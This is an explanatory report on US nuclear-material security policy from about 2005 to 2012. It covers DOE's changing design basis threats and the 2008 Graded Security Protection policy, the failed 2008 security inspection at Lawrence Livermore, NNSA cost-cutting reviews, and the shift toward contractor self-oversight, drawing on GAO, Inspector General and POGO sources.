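GAO recommended a single, fully funded plan for the whole department that covered the elite force, new technology and consolidation. DOE agreed but replied with a list of separate efforts, including a consolidation committee set up in February 2005. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) found that after nearly two years of planning, the committee had drafted only two of its eight plans. The committee's leadership had changed, it had initially lacked data on how much material each site stored, and it was unclear who in DOE could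 approve its plans. Meanwhile, DOE expected to spend $464 million on storing and securing material at Lawrence Livermore from fiscal year 2007 through 2014, and over $800 million at Hanford through 2018.

DOE thought GAO gave it too little credit and pointed out that plutonium shipments to Savannah River would begin in October 2007. Robert Alvarez, an adviser to the Energy Secretary in the Clinton administration, blamed the slow progress on the sites' interests. He said a site that gave up its material also lost part of its budget and prestige, according to *5 Nuclear Facilities To Miss Upcoming Security Deadline* (2007), a New York Times story reprinted in The Tech. NNSA eventually removed all its Category I material from two sites, Sandia in 2008 and Lawrence Livermore in 2012.

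### The same material under another regulator

The consolidation plans covered only government sites. Private companies also stored and processed Category I material, mainly under contract to DOE, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear facilities, set their security requirements. *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, an opinion article in The Hill presenting POGO's view, named two such facilities, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia. Both made fuel for Navy reactors, and together they were allowed to store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium.

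In September 2007, GAO published a short summary of a classified comparison of DOE and NRC. The two agencies had once aimed for comparable protection, and NRC had tightened its requirements in 2000 for that reason. By 2007, DOE was using its 2005 DBT and NRC was using its 2003 DBT, and the two differed. The summary does not give the numbers. The Hill article claimed that the companies prepared for about half as many attackers as DOE sites, with far less lethal weapons.

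GAO reported that NRC's licensees did not have the same legal authority as DOE sites to acquire fully automatic weapons or use deadly force to protect the material. DOE also had better developed computer models and force-on-force tests.

NRC limited its DBT to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. It considered anything larger the responsibility of federal, state and local authorities. But DOE's guards also worked for private companies, so private employment alone cannot explain NRC's lower limit. The size of attack that guards can defeat also depends heavily on the weapons and legal powers the government allows them. DOE expected an attack on one of its own sites to be over before outside help arrived. If the same was true at Erwin and Lynchburg, it is hard to see who would have stopped an attack above NRC's limit.

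GAO recommended a common DBT for all sites with Category I material, but NNSA and NRC rejected this. In a letter to Shays, NRC (2007) argued that the sites' material differed in type, quantity and attractiveness to terrorists, so protection should depend on what could happen at each site. DOE had used similar reasoning for its graded approach. NRC also objected to using the Postulated Threat as the main standard, because the document warned against relying on it alone to change security programmes.

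GAO replied that all these sites held significant quantities of Category I material and should therefore have the same level of protection. This argument is persuasive if the companies' uranium was as useful to terrorists as DOE's, but the public documents do not show whether it was. The agencies disagreed less about the guards' powers. NRC was already working on rules for heavier weapons, and noted that both facilities had received increased authority from their state governments.

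### The security budget doubles

NNSA's physical security budget roughly doubled between fiscal years 2001 and 2008, according to figures GAO published in 2014, which are not adjusted for inflation. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | Change from previous year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 359.7 | |
| 2002 | 456.8 | +97.2 |
| 2003 | 480.3 | +23.5 |
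| 2004 | 544.9 | +64.6 |
| 2005 | 616.0 | +71.1 |
| 2006 | 666.7 | +50.7 |
| 2007 | 656.7 | −10.0 |
| 2008 | 728.0 | +71.4 |

The biggest annual increase came in fiscal year 2002, when sites were paying for the higher alert levels and DOE had not yet issued a new DBT. The budget rose by another $248 million between 2003 and 2008, as sites worked to meet the new policies. If guards accounted for their usual share of around 60 percent of the budget in 2008, they cost about $437 million.

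These figures understate the full cost because they generally exclude cyber security, the transport of nuclear material and security-related construction. For example, NNSA listed the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility (HEUMF), which it was building at Y-12, among the major construction projects that would improve security.

The sites outside NNSA had separate budgets. In 2005, their security officials estimated that the sites might together need an additional $384 million to $584 million over several years to meet the 2004 policy.

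### Chasing a moving standard

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Implementation of the 2003 Design Basis Threat* (October 2005) found that permanent upgrades for the 2003 policy were behind schedule. NNSA was relying on more expensive interim measures instead, and DOE had not fully evaluated either the upgrades or the interim measures. One interim measure was more guard overtime, according to ASIS International's article on the audit, *Nuclear Assets Vulnerable* (2006).

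The Inspector General's 2007 follow-up was more favourable. NNSA's sites had certified that they met the 2003 policy on time, and the auditors saw no reason to question this. Of the seven sites, counting the transport office, three had relied on permanent upgrades. Another three also needed interim measures, such as repositioning guards or suspending some operations. The seventh had permission to defer part of the requirements.

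The auditors did not name this site, but it may have been Y-12. In October 2006, POGO (2006) told Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman in a letter that he had granted Y-12 a waiver because it could meet neither the 2003 nor the 2005 policy. POGO asked what good a standard was if DOE waived it for a site that could not meet it. Under DOE's rules, a waiver lets a site depart from the requirements in a way that would create a potential weakness, but the site must take compensatory measures. The uranium could therefore still be secure under a waiver, depending on how well those measures worked.

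NNSA also had limited means of checking security at its sites. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2007) found that five of the six site offices had lacked the required number of security staff since NNSA began operating, and that DOE's database of security deficiencies was incomplete.

DOE changed its security policies faster than it could plan and pay for the work they required. Between October 2004 and April 2005, DOE teams visited key sites to test the sites' preliminary plans for meeting the 2004 policy. The sites had to submit full plans by the end of July 2005. DOE intended to use the teams' findings to justify its budget for fiscal year 2007, which began in October 2006. But it replaced the policy in November 2005, four months after the plans were due and before that budget took effect.

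The earlier work may still have been useful. NNSA called the upgrades for the 2003 policy a strong foundation for later ones, and a better wall or radio helps however many attackers there are. Overtime and suspended operations had no lasting value. NNSA's headquarters security office improved its planning for the 2005 policy by managing the work under one project plan for all NNSA sites and having each site submit several options with estimates of their effectiveness.

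Congress had passed a law requiring DOE to submit plans for meeting the requirements, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could approve a delay. In 2006, DOE told Congress that six of 11 sites would meet the 2008 deadline. *Auditors Find Security Upgrades at Several Nuclear Sites Are Lagging* (Maeven, 2007), a blog post that reposts part of a New York Times story, lists the other five: the Nevada Test Site, Hanford, Idaho, Los Alamos and Y-12. In July 2007, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that Oak Ridge National Laboratory would also be late, which left five sites on schedule. The laboratory would need until 2015 to dilute its uranium. Idaho would not finish until 2013, four years later than DOE had estimated.

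Brian acknowledged that the deadline was tight, but thought the sites would not have these problems if DOE had taken consolidation seriously. Michael Kilpatrick, a deputy chief of HSS, replied that the work under way would further improve some of the most secure facilities in the country. He said that all sites now met the 2003 DBT, which DOE had since replaced twice, and were working towards the 2005 one.

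## The Graded Security Protection policy of 2008

On 12 August 2008, DOE replaced the 2005 DBT with the Graded Security Protection (GSP) policy, less than five months before most sites had to meet the DBT's requirements. Most sites then stopped working towards those requirements.

### What outsiders can know about a secret order

The public part of the Department of Energy's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) is a cover sheet of a few lines. The policy is DOE Order 470.3B, which HSS initiated and which cancels Order 470.3A of November 2005. It is marked as secret, containing restricted data (a legal category of information about nuclear weapons) and closed to foreign nationals. DOE certified the order on 10 May 2011, so it was still in force then. The cover sheet gives no information about attackers, sites or deadlines.

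In January 2010, GAO called the GSP policy "conceptually identical" to the earlier DBTs, so it presumably still described the attackers a site had to defeat. For sites with Category I material, however, these attackers were generally fewer and less capable than in the 2005 DBT. The official reason, according to GAO's 2014 report, was that HSS had reduced some requirements to reflect updated intelligence assessments of what potential adversaries could do.

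The policy also gave NNSA and its sites more freedom to design their defences and to evaluate how well they worked. Sites already had some freedom over design, since DOE's orders set the requirements but not how each site would meet them, as a committee member explained at a 2010 U.S. Senate hearing on the guards. Freedom over evaluation was riskier, because a site that helps choose its own test can more easily pass it. But HSS still inspected the sites, and the public documents do not show how far the new freedom went.

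Unlike the earlier DBTs, the GSP policy had no deadline. The sites had to keep meeting the 2003 DBT while they studied the new policy and made plans, so DOE was still holding most of them to a standard it had replaced with a tougher one in 2004.

GAO checked DOE's 2007 claim that all its sites could meet the 2003 DBT. It looked at the six sites that were to keep Category I material for the foreseeable future. One had already implemented the 2005 DBT, and the other five had approved security plans for the 2003 version. DOE's inspectors had tested almost all of these plans, and the guards performed effectively in most cases. One site's guard force was rated "needs improvement" in 2008.

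### What "graded" means

DOE had graded its security for years before it adopted the name "Graded Security Protection" in 2008. "Graded" can refer to the protection, the assumed attacker or the requirements for an individual site.

Graded protection means guarding more dangerous material more heavily against the same enemy. DOE grades protection through its Categories I to IV and through its protection strategies, which the 2003 DBT assigned according to the material at each site. The 2008 policy very probably kept this kind of grading, since GAO found the concept unchanged.

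Grading the attacker means assuming that more terrorists will attack some targets than others. The 2003 DBT clearly did this by setting a higher number for finished weapons than for plutonium and uranium, over the objections of DOE's own inspectors. There is less evidence that the 2008 policy did. *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures*, a POGO statement from August 2008, cited unnamed sources who said that Pantex and the office that transports weapons would stay at the highest level, comparable to the 2004 DBT, while requirements at some other sites would fall. GAO's statement that the attackers were "generally" fewer is consistent with such exceptions but does not confirm them.

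The best-supported change in 2008 is grading by site, which means that two sites with the same material can face different requirements. GAO described the GSP policy as "tailored to risks at specific sites" in its March 2009 report on Lawrence Livermore, and said in its 2014 report that the policy recognised sites' differing needs more than earlier versions had. POGO's sources expected a committee of experts to analyse the requirements for each site. In 2003, by contrast, DOE's main site-by-site decision was whether terrorists could build an improvised nuclear device at the site, which depended largely on the material.

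Danielle Brian of POGO asked why sites guarding the same material should have different requirements. Geography is part of the answer. Y-12 has a protected area of 154 acres on a hilly, wooded site of about one square mile, while the Nevada Test Site has 17 protected acres within 1,350 square miles of dry lake beds and mountains, so the two need different defences. But the earlier DBTs already allowed for this by fixing the number of attackers and letting each site work out how to defeat them. If the 2008 policy went further, it must have varied something else, such as the attackers, the protection strategy or the standard for passing. The public record does not show which.

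The table compares the five policies.

| Policy | Issued | Deadline | Change in the terrorist threat | What drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 DBT | April or June 1999 (GAO gives both) | Unknown | Unknown | The 1998 Postulated Threat, whose number DOE copied |
| 2003 DBT | May 2003 | End of September 2006 | Up | The 2001 attacks and, according to DOE officials, limited funds |
| 2004 DBT | October 2004 | October 2008 | Up | Criticism from GAO and Congress, and a new review of intelligence |
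| 2005 DBT | November 2005 | End of 2008 at most sites | Up from 2003; down from 2004 according to POGO | Cost, according to POGO; official reason unknown |
| GSP policy | August 2008 | None | Generally down from 2005; unknown compared with 2003 | Updated intelligence, according to HSS; cost, according to POGO |

### The 2008 inspection at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in the densely populated San Francisco Bay Area, kept its plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a facility called the Superblock. In October 2007, NNSA decided to remove all the Category I material and declared the laboratory a "non-enduring" site. The Acting Deputy Secretary of Energy agreed on 7 March 2008. Livermore then had to meet only the 2003 DBT, and DOE redirected the money for further security upgrades to removing the material. Until the removal was finished, the guards still had to practise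 denial of task.

POGO's *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) objected that this exemption defied the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had said in 2007 that sites with weapons-grade material must meet the DBT. DOE and NNSA thought the benefit of removing the material faster outweighed the risk of going without the upgrades. Their argument was reasonable, provided Livermore could meet the lower standard in the meantime.

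The laboratory held a full force-on-force test against the 2003 threat in December 2006, and NNSA approved its security plan the following month. But HSS inspectors who visited from 15 to 24 April 2008 gave the lowest possible rating, "significant weakness", to both the protective force and the protection of classified documents and parts. They made 54 findings, including 16 on cyber security.

According to POGO, which cited Time magazine, the mock terrorists won in two scenarios, stealing simulated nuclear material in one and setting off a simulated improvised nuclear device on the spot in the other. GAO did not publish the outcome, but it reported that guards did well in individual tests and fought poorly as a team. They communicated badly, did not go to the fighting positions in their response plan, and took too long to put on chemical masks. Their commanders could not direct them effectively.

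The people running the exercise also made mistakes that might have affected the result, such as failing to tell participants about simulated explosions. The inspectors and the laboratory both blamed these mistakes on lack of practice. Livermore had not held a full force-on-force test for 16 months, although DOE required one every year.

An armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun was a key part of the security plan, but it had numerous technical problems. Officers could not test the gun at the Superblock because of safety and security concerns, or train with it at the nearby range because of environmental concerns.

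### Why the problems went unnoticed

Livermore's managers already knew about some of the vehicle's mechanical faults. They did not know how serious these were because their tests measured only how quickly officers reached the weapon and positioned it, not how well it would work in an attack. The laboratory nevertheless reported each quarter that it had completed 100 percent of the required tests on every essential part of the defence, including the vehicle, but it did not report the results.

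NNSA's Livermore Site Office rated the laboratory satisfactory in every area in its annual survey, completed in September 2007. The office noted that the laboratory had not held enough alarm-response tests, but still praised it for sustaining a defence against the 2003 threat. The office's staff had judged the guards largely from the contractor's own records and test programme, without testing them independently. They had little formal training in conducting surveys, and one official described their methods as an "oral tradition". A DOE official told GAO that both the contractor's self-assessment and the federal survey were "broken".

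The results for nuclear material accounting support this explanation. The inspectors had no findings in that area, where the contractor's self-assessment covered every element and included suitable performance tests. A single comparison within one laboratory is weak evidence, but it suggests that self-assessment can work if the contractor tests performance as well as checking compliance.

Livermore's own analysis named the allocation of resources as the largest root cause, and site office officials agreed that the budget could not cover everything. The inspectors, however, thought the laboratory had enough money and staff. The laboratory's spending choices could have been poor under either view, and the laboratory itself concluded that a different allocation might have prevented the problems.

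Other causes were partly outside the laboratory's control. The University of California had run it for more than 50 years until October 2007, when Lawrence Livermore National Security, a new company in which the university was a partner, took over. Staff worried about their pensions during the change, and the annual force-on-force test was delayed. Experienced employees left after DOE declared the site non-enduring. DOE had also made the vulnerability assessments harder to complete by repeatedly changing the DBT between 2003 and 2005.

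NNSA paid the company only $1.3 million, or 9 percent, of the fee available for safe and secure operations, which implies a loss of about $13 million. NNSA cited the inspection as one reason. POGO put the cost of the failed test at almost $16 million, but that is roughly the company's entire shortfall from its maximum fee that year, including a $1.5 million penalty for losing key staff.

Livermore then began to practise, and its guards performed successfully in four full-scale exercises in August and November 2008. The extra testing raised their overtime by 30 percent and left a $5.5 million gap in the 2009 budget, which NNSA's headquarters security office covered. By December, the laboratory reported that it had completed 74 percent of its planned steps in the four weakest areas. Site office officials described a "cultural shift" towards relying less on the contractor's assurances and more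 on independent federal tests.

GAO doubted that the improvement would last. In 1999, inspectors had found Livermore's vulnerability assessments deficient. By 2000 they considered the assessments a model for the whole weapons complex, but in 2008 they found them deficient again. The laboratory seemed less alarmed than its inspectors, rating 57 percent of the findings as low risk and the rest as negligible. It based these ratings partly on the low likelihood of a worst-case attack, reasoning that could make almost any failure of the guards look minor.

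### Moving the material out

The lasting remedy was to remove the material from Livermore. NNSA first planned to finish the removal by the end of fiscal year 2014 but brought the date forward to 2012. Livermore had to stabilise the material, pack it into more than 250 special containers and send them to several other sites. Each package of plutonium oxide took about two months to prepare. The laboratory estimated the cost at $41.3 million over five years, without allowing for inflation or unexpected problems. To keep enough guards until the removal was complete, it offered those who stayed up to $50,000 each over three years.

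POGO wanted the work finished by the end of 2010 and asked why the laboratory had laid off people who knew how to package the material. POGO suggested borrowing qualified staff from other sites. GAO agreed with NNSA and the laboratory that no feasible option would speed up the work substantially. The processing equipment already ran day and night, new equipment would take several years to start up, and other sites had no room for unpackaged material. By March 2009, Livermore had reduced its stock by 55 percent, and NNSA removed the last of the Category I material in 2012.

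### Did DOE lower the bar?

In an August 2008 statement, POGO pointed out that the new policy came soon after the failure at Livermore. "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules," said Peter Stockton, POGO's senior investigator. In 2009, POGO said it believed requirements at some sites might fall below even those of the 2003 DBT.

The timing does not support a direct link between the new policy and Livermore's failed inspection. On 12 March 2008, a month before the inspection, HSS head Glenn Podonsky told a House subcommittee that he was re-examining the 2005 DBT, George Lobsenz reported in the trade publication Defense Daily. The new policy also did not help the laboratory, because Livermore was already exempt from the 2005 DBT and had failed against the 2003 one, which was still the interim standard.

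It is harder to dismiss the broader charge that DOE reduced the threat its sites had to plan for because it could not afford the defence. Podonsky called the intelligence behind the 2005 DBT "rather dated", but he also said DOE needed to decide whether to spend the large sums that compliance would require. Several sites were going to miss the deadline, and DOE had suspended compliance at Y-12. DOE cited intelligence to justify the 2008 reduction, but it had been selective about intelligence before, when it set the 2003 threat below the Postulated Threat.

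Still, DOE should be able to lower an estimate when the evidence changes. Otherwise, sites would keep paying for guards against attackers nobody expected any more, and that money could do more good elsewhere, as the removal work at Livermore showed. Lobsenz's sources said new analyses gave a better picture of the threat to particular sites. According to GAO, DOE and the Pentagon updated their joint assessment in 2011 and described terrorists as less capable than the 2008 policy assumed. This suggests the 2008 policy did not set the threat too low. But GAO also described the update as at least partly an effort to find unnecessary security costs, so it was not entirely independent of the budget.

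POGO reported that Pantex kept the highest requirements, but that does not show why. DOE might have kept them there because finished weapons were the most attractive target, or because Pantex could already meet the standard.

The order of events and the differences in cuts between sites would be better evidence of why DOE lowered its requirements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intelligence agencies lowered their estimate from 12 attackers to 9 before DOE knew what each site could afford, and DOE then required every comparable site to defeat 9. That would look like an honest revision. If DOE instead required only 6 at the sites that could defeat no more than 6, and 9 at the others, without any intelligence to explain the difference, money would more likely be the reason. Checking this would require the drafts of the 2008 policy, the dated intelligence assessments, and the sites'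 cost estimates and test results. Much of this material is classified, so only auditors with the right clearances could make the comparison.

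## Cutting costs and rewriting the rules, 2009 to 2012

In 2009, the year after NNSA's physical security budget peaked, DOE and NNSA each began to change how they regulated their contractors. They wanted to cut unnecessary security spending, relax rules that slowed the sites' work, and reduce federal oversight by leaving more of the checking to the contractors.

### The complaint about red tape

Some officials and contractors at DOE and NNSA thought the rules were too prescriptive because they specified how to protect something instead of what result to achieve. According to GAO, people at the Pentagon and the National Research Council shared this concern. They believed that burdensome rules and excessive oversight made the sites less productive and might be driving up the cost of security.

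DOE's annual cost of securing its nuclear weapons facilities rose from $550 million in 2002 to about $930 million in 2010, according to *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* (2011), a press release about a National Research Council study. But HSS and NNSA officials attributed much of the growth in NNSA's budget to weaknesses identified after the 2001 attacks, so red tape explained at most part of the increase.

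HSS had written many of the rules and agreed that there were too many. In the Department of Energy newsletter *Department Makes Progress in Reforming Directives and Approach to Oversight and Enforcement* (2010), HSS explained that adding a new rule is often easier for a large bureaucracy than adjusting the old ones. It also argued that some detailed requirements had already achieved their purpose.

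On 16 March 2010, Deputy Secretary of Energy Daniel Poneman issued a reform plan for safety and security. Contractors would tailor their security programmes to their own circumstances, and decisions would move to the lowest appropriate level of contractor and federal management. HSS listed 24 directives for possible cancellation and expected to cut the number of its safety and security directives by more than half.

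Lobsenz pointed out in *DOE To Eliminate 'Low-Value' Safety, Security Requirements* that DOE had not asked for public comment beforehand. In Ploughshares' *Safety oversight trimmed at U.S. nuclear labs*, Peter Stockton of POGO argued that DOE should strengthen oversight. He cited recent security failures, including one at Livermore, whose defences failed in a mock terrorist attack in 2008. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2010), a federal body that oversees safety at DOE's nuclear weapons facilities, noted in a letter to the Energy Secretary that DOE was contemplating "dramatic reductions" in directives under the plan.

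DOE consulted the board and added safeguards in its *Project Management Plan* (2010). DOE now said it wanted fewer rules to make them clearer, without lowering standards. A team of managers would review each draft against a checklist, which included whether the draft gave contractors flexibility without increasing risk. The board's legal duty to review directives covered only safety, and the plan gave no outside body a comparable role for security. For the security rules, DOE intended to build on a review that NNSA had already started.

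### Counting every guard post

In 2009, NNSA began its Zero-Based Security Review, which re-examined its whole physical security programme. The name presumably refers to zero-based budgeting, in which managers must justify all their spending afresh, not just increases. DNS largely directed the review and carried it out with the contractors who secured the sites.

DNS wanted to compare spending across sites, so it raised the number of standard cost categories from 30 to 41 and issued guidelines on what the physical security budget could pay for. Each site also had to fill in a spreadsheet covering every guard post and patrol, with the number of guards, their hours, average pay and equipment. A large site could have dozens of posts and patrols. The reform was meant to reduce paperwork, and this added more, but DNS officials said it gave them a much clearer picture of costs, and some sites found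 it easier to compare themselves with others.

In 2011 and 2012, teams of NNSA officials and contractors used the guidelines to review six sites in detail. They called these reviews "deep dives". The seventh site, the Kansas City Plant, had a much smaller security budget and had undergone a narrower review of its guards in 2010. The deep-dive teams looked for measures that went beyond DOE and NNSA requirements, especially measures not directly related to protecting Category I material. They often recommended merging or eliminating guard posts and patrols, and in a few cases buying new technology that would save money later.

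DNS officials estimated that the reforms could save about $53 million, roughly 7 percent of the 2008 physical security budget. NNSA had begun to achieve some of these savings, but GAO found it difficult to tell how much the reforms had saved overall, partly because some sites were also cutting costs on their own. The savings NNSA could document were small. For example, a joint purchasing agreement saved about $245,000 on 2,900 protective masks.

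Officials and contractors at several sites worried that some of the recommended cuts would create inappropriate risks. They considered certain posts and patrols critical, even though these did not directly protect Category I material. The formula for interruption shows how a review could undervalue such a patrol. In the earlier invented example, the perimeter alarm detected thieves 80 percent of the time and the door alarm 50 percent, so the probability of interruption was 0.9. Suppose a roving patrol independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting the thieves in time. When both alarms work, the patrol raises the probability only from 0.9 to 0.93 and looks like a waste of money. But if the perimeter alarm is broken, the patrol raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.65.

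Sites could refuse recommendations because NNSA's site offices, not DNS, administered the contracts. Los Alamos received 24 recommendations after its review in January 2012. Laboratory contractors told GAO that they rejected five partly because the changes would probably have increased security risks. They did not adopt another six for reasons such as high costs or the traffic hazards of automating certain vehicle gates.

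Los Alamos reported saving nearly $700,000 in fiscal year 2013 from the recommendations it accepted. But it had agreed to eliminate one guard post that another NNSA programme considered necessary. That programme took over paying for the post, so the cost left the laboratory's security budget but NNSA still paid it.

### Preparing for a weaker enemy

DNS also hoped to save money by changing the threat policy. The 2011 assessment by DOE and the Pentagon provided grounds for the change, because it rated terrorists as less capable than the 2008 GSP policy assumed. It was an update of the Nuclear Security Threat Capabilities Assessment, probably the successor to the Postulated Threat.

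HSS was drafting a revision of the GSP policy that would let Category I sites prepare for a less demanding terrorist attack. The draft also covered a wider range of threats from people other than terrorists. Before DOE issued it, DNS began working with HSS and some of the sites to use the draft to evaluate defences and look for security measures to reduce.

Y-12 had still not fully complied with the 2008 policy, which had no deadline. In December 2011, the DNS chief sent a memorandum directing the site to suspend further action towards full compliance. The chief argued that the revised policy would probably make the expense unnecessary, and that continuing would complicate plans to reduce Y-12's guard force substantially once the revision took effect.

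Most sites had done something similar in 2008, when they stopped working towards the 2005 DBT, but DOE had already approved its replacement by then. In December 2011 the next replacement was still a draft, which DOE could delay, change or abandon.

The decision was reasonable if the new policy was coming soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y-12 needed two years and $20 million to comply, and that DOE would lower the standard in six months. The site would save most of the money and lose nothing, since it could not have finished the work before the standard changed. If the new policy took three years, Y-12 would spend at least a year below a standard it could have met. If DOE never lowered the standard, the site would have fallen behind on work it still had to do.

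In the meantime, the 2008 policy stayed in force, so Y-12 remained below DOE's official standard on the instructions of NNSA's security office. Public documents do not show how far below it was. An expiry date on the suspension would have limited the risk, but GAO mentions none. HSS abandoned its plans for the lighter policy after the July 2012 break-in, and by March 2014 DOE had not issued a revision.

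### Fewer guards at Y-12

In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12, like its other sites, to plan for less security funding. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the guard contractor responded by ending nightly interior patrols and reducing the number of roving patrols. Shortly before the break-in, the contractor announced plans to cut 70 people from the protective force, some of them involuntarily. After the break-in, NNSA cancelled those cuts and temporarily increased patrols.

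Officials gave different reasons for the reductions. Contractor officials blamed tight budgets. NNSA headquarters said the main reasons were changes in the site's footprint and new technology, and DNS officials told GAO that at least some of the reductions followed security improvements made after 2008. The December memorandum shows that DNS also expected a weaker official threat to justify a smaller force.

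All of these could be true, but some justify cuts better than others. Replacing guards with technology is sensible if the technology works and somebody responds to it. Cutting guards because terrorists seem less capable is harder to defend before DOE has formally adopted the lower estimate. A tight budget explains why a site cut its patrols, but doesn't show whether the site could do without them.

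### NNSA writes its own rules

While DOE was revising its directives, working groups of NNSA and contractor security specialists drafted six Policy Letters to replace some of those directives at NNSA sites. The NNSA Administrator issues policy through these letters. Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S. nuclear safety agency unveils new data, physical security controls* reported that NNSA adopted two of the six on 2 July 2010, after a year-long review. The other four remained drafts.

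At NNSA sites, Policy Letter 70.2 replaced the Department of Energy's *DOE M 470.4-2A, Physical Protection* (2009), which was less than a year old. Another NNSA letter, *NAP-70.4 Chg 1, Information Security* (2010), replaced DOE's manual on classified information. NNSA made the new rules binding by putting them into its contracts in place of the manuals. It began to rescind both letters after the break-in, although NAP-70.4 formally remained in force until November 2016.

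The Kansas City Plant had already tried something similar. In 2006, the NNSA Administrator asked for security requirements specific to the plant, partly to improve productivity, and plant officials and contractors later helped NNSA write the Policy Letters. But the plant did mostly non-nuclear work, so its experience applied more to protecting documents than to protecting uranium.

The letters kept much of DOE's policy. The main changes concerned classified information, and the table shows the examples that GAO gives.

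| Subject | DOE rule | NNSA rule from July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified documents and electronic media | Staff may not leave them unattended for long, even in a locked security area. | Sites may let staff leave items up to the "secret" level unattended in a locked area during the workday, for example over lunch. |
| Rooms containing classified material | Sites must be able to detect intruders throughout the room, and must test the equipment thoroughly and often. | Sites concentrate on doors and other "credible pathways", and may test less rigorously. |
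| Removable media, such as thumb drives | Sites must track certain classified items. | Sites need not track items up to the "secret" level. |
| Keys and entry logs | Sites must track keys, and staff must log in and out even where they normally work. | Sites need not track keys for lower-risk facilities, and staff need not log in and out of certain areas where they normally work. |

Some of these changes were uncontroversial. DOE itself later stopped requiring sites to track secret-level removable media. Several sites switched off or removed motion sensors no longer needed to protect classified information, which reduced testing and maintenance and potentially left fewer false alarms for guards to handle. Other changes seemed too risky to some sites. Sandia did not let its staff leave classified information unattended for long periods, because security infractions there had already increased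 somewhat.

In the letters, NNSA also gave contractors more authority to decide on security measures and accept some risks themselves, particularly for activities it considered less risky and less consequential. A contractor knows its buildings and work better than headquarters does, so it may be better at spotting a pointless rule. But it also has an incentive to accept too much risk, because it benefits when work goes faster, while the government bears most of the damage if secrets leak.

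### What the saved time was worth

The best figures on the benefits come from Lawrence Livermore. A 2009 study there concluded that letting staff leave classified information out in locked areas during the workday could prevent up to $48.5 million a year in lost productivity, with no "discernible" increase in security risk. The laboratory adopted the change but did not routinely measure its effects during the reforms. In 2013, its contractor estimated the benefit at between $16.2 million and $65.2 million a year, with an average of $36.9 million, depending on how much employees used the option.

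The range is so wide because an error of a few minutes per person per day changes the result by millions of dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 employees work 220 days a year and an hour of their time costs $100. Saving each of them 10 minutes a day is worth about $18 million a year, and saving 30 minutes is worth $55 million.

These sums also represent working time, not money that NNSA could take out of the security budget, and that time is valuable only if employees use it for work. The contractor that produced the later estimate benefited from the looser rule, and neither estimate quantified the added risk. The change may well have been worthwhile, since the areas were still locked, but the estimates of its benefits were much less precise than they looked.

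### HSS objects

HSS had supported NNSA's review of security requirements at first, but it often disagreed that the changes in the Policy Letters were necessary. In a March 2012 draft "special study" of DOE and NNSA security policies, it warned that the letters gave contractors overly broad authority. It also thought they did not clearly separate the government's decisions and risks from the contractor's. HSS was not a neutral critic, since it had written the manuals that NNSA replaced, but it did not oppose giving contractors more flexibility in principle and was leading DOE's own effort to do so.

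The DNS chief rejected the criticism in an April 2012 memorandum to the HSS deputy chief for operations. The chief maintained that the issued letters and the remaining drafts NNSA was preparing to issue clearly separated federal from contractor authority.

A dispute at Y-12 in March 2012 supports HSS's position. NNSA officials watched a contractor test its own motion sensors outside a building that contained classified material. The contractor had decided that a more rigorous test was unnecessary and had used the flexibility in the Policy Letters to approve an easier one. The officials concluded that the test violated DOE and NNSA policy, and that the contractor had exceeded its authority and put the material at risk. Other NNSA officials at the site eventually decided there was no security vulnerability. They may have been right about the sensors, but the contractor had still effectively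 exempted itself from a federal requirement.

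## Relying on contractors to check themselves, 2010 to 2012

NNSA officials saw the easier sensor test at Y-12 in March 2012, and objected to it, while watching the contractor inspect itself. Some site offices now oversaw security largely this way and held fewer inspections of their own. The National Research Council and others called this "hands-off, eyes-on" oversight, in which federal staff watched the contractor's results but left most of the checking to the company.

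The approach depended on contractor assurance systems, which companies use to monitor their own performance and to find and correct problems. According to GAO's *Department of Energy*, a 2005 DOE policy required M&O contractors to have one. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013) lists the parts: internal and external assessments, feedback from workers, a way of managing known problems, lessons learned, and performance measures. A 2008 NNSA directive paired these systems with "focused Federal oversight", so the government was still supposed to check the contractors' work.

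Under the older approach, which officials called transactional, a federal inspector checked whether the contractor had met each requirement, for example by looking at the picture from a camera. Under the new, systems-based approach, the inspector looked at how the contractor kept track of broken cameras, and at some of the records. This took fewer people, but an inspector who relied on the records would not learn about a broken camera the contractor had not recorded.

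### The Kansas City model

DOE and NNSA announced plans for this kind of oversight in 2002 and 2003. In April 2006, the NNSA Administrator told the Kansas City Plant to adopt it first because he thought progress was too slow. The plant makes more than 85 percent of the components in a nuclear weapon, all of them non-nuclear. GAO described the results in a July 2014 report.

The plant replaced many DOE rules with industrial or site-specific standards and cut its operating requirements from 160 to 71 by 2009. A board of federal and contractor staff screened 370 new directives and rejected 235. For lower-risk work, the site office reviewed the contractor's systems and data instead of checking compliance. It also relied more on outside reviewers, such as the foundation that runs the Missouri Quality Award.

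NNSA tied the contractor's fee to five outcomes: meeting the schedule, meeting product specifications, managing cost, managing assets and staff, and meeting contract standards. Officials wanted to pay for "what" the contractor did rather than "how" it met requirements. Security presumably came under contract standards.

A January 2008 review commissioned by the plant estimated the first year's savings at nearly $14 million, about 3 percent of the plant's budget. Nobody repeated the analysis in later years. HSS thought the model could provide enough oversight at lower cost, but in March 2008 it reported that staff shortages had kept the site office from completing a significant share of its planned security reviews. HSS also called for careful analysis before NNSA extended the model to sites with more complex hazards, or with contractors that were not yet good at finding their own weaknesses.

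GAO listed the conditions that had helped at Kansas City, including strong support from NNSA's leaders. The table compares the other conditions with those at Y-12.

| Condition | Kansas City | Y-12 in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, non-nuclear work | Yes. The plant was in the lowest category for nuclear material. | No. The site held Category I material and had dozens of nuclear facilities. |
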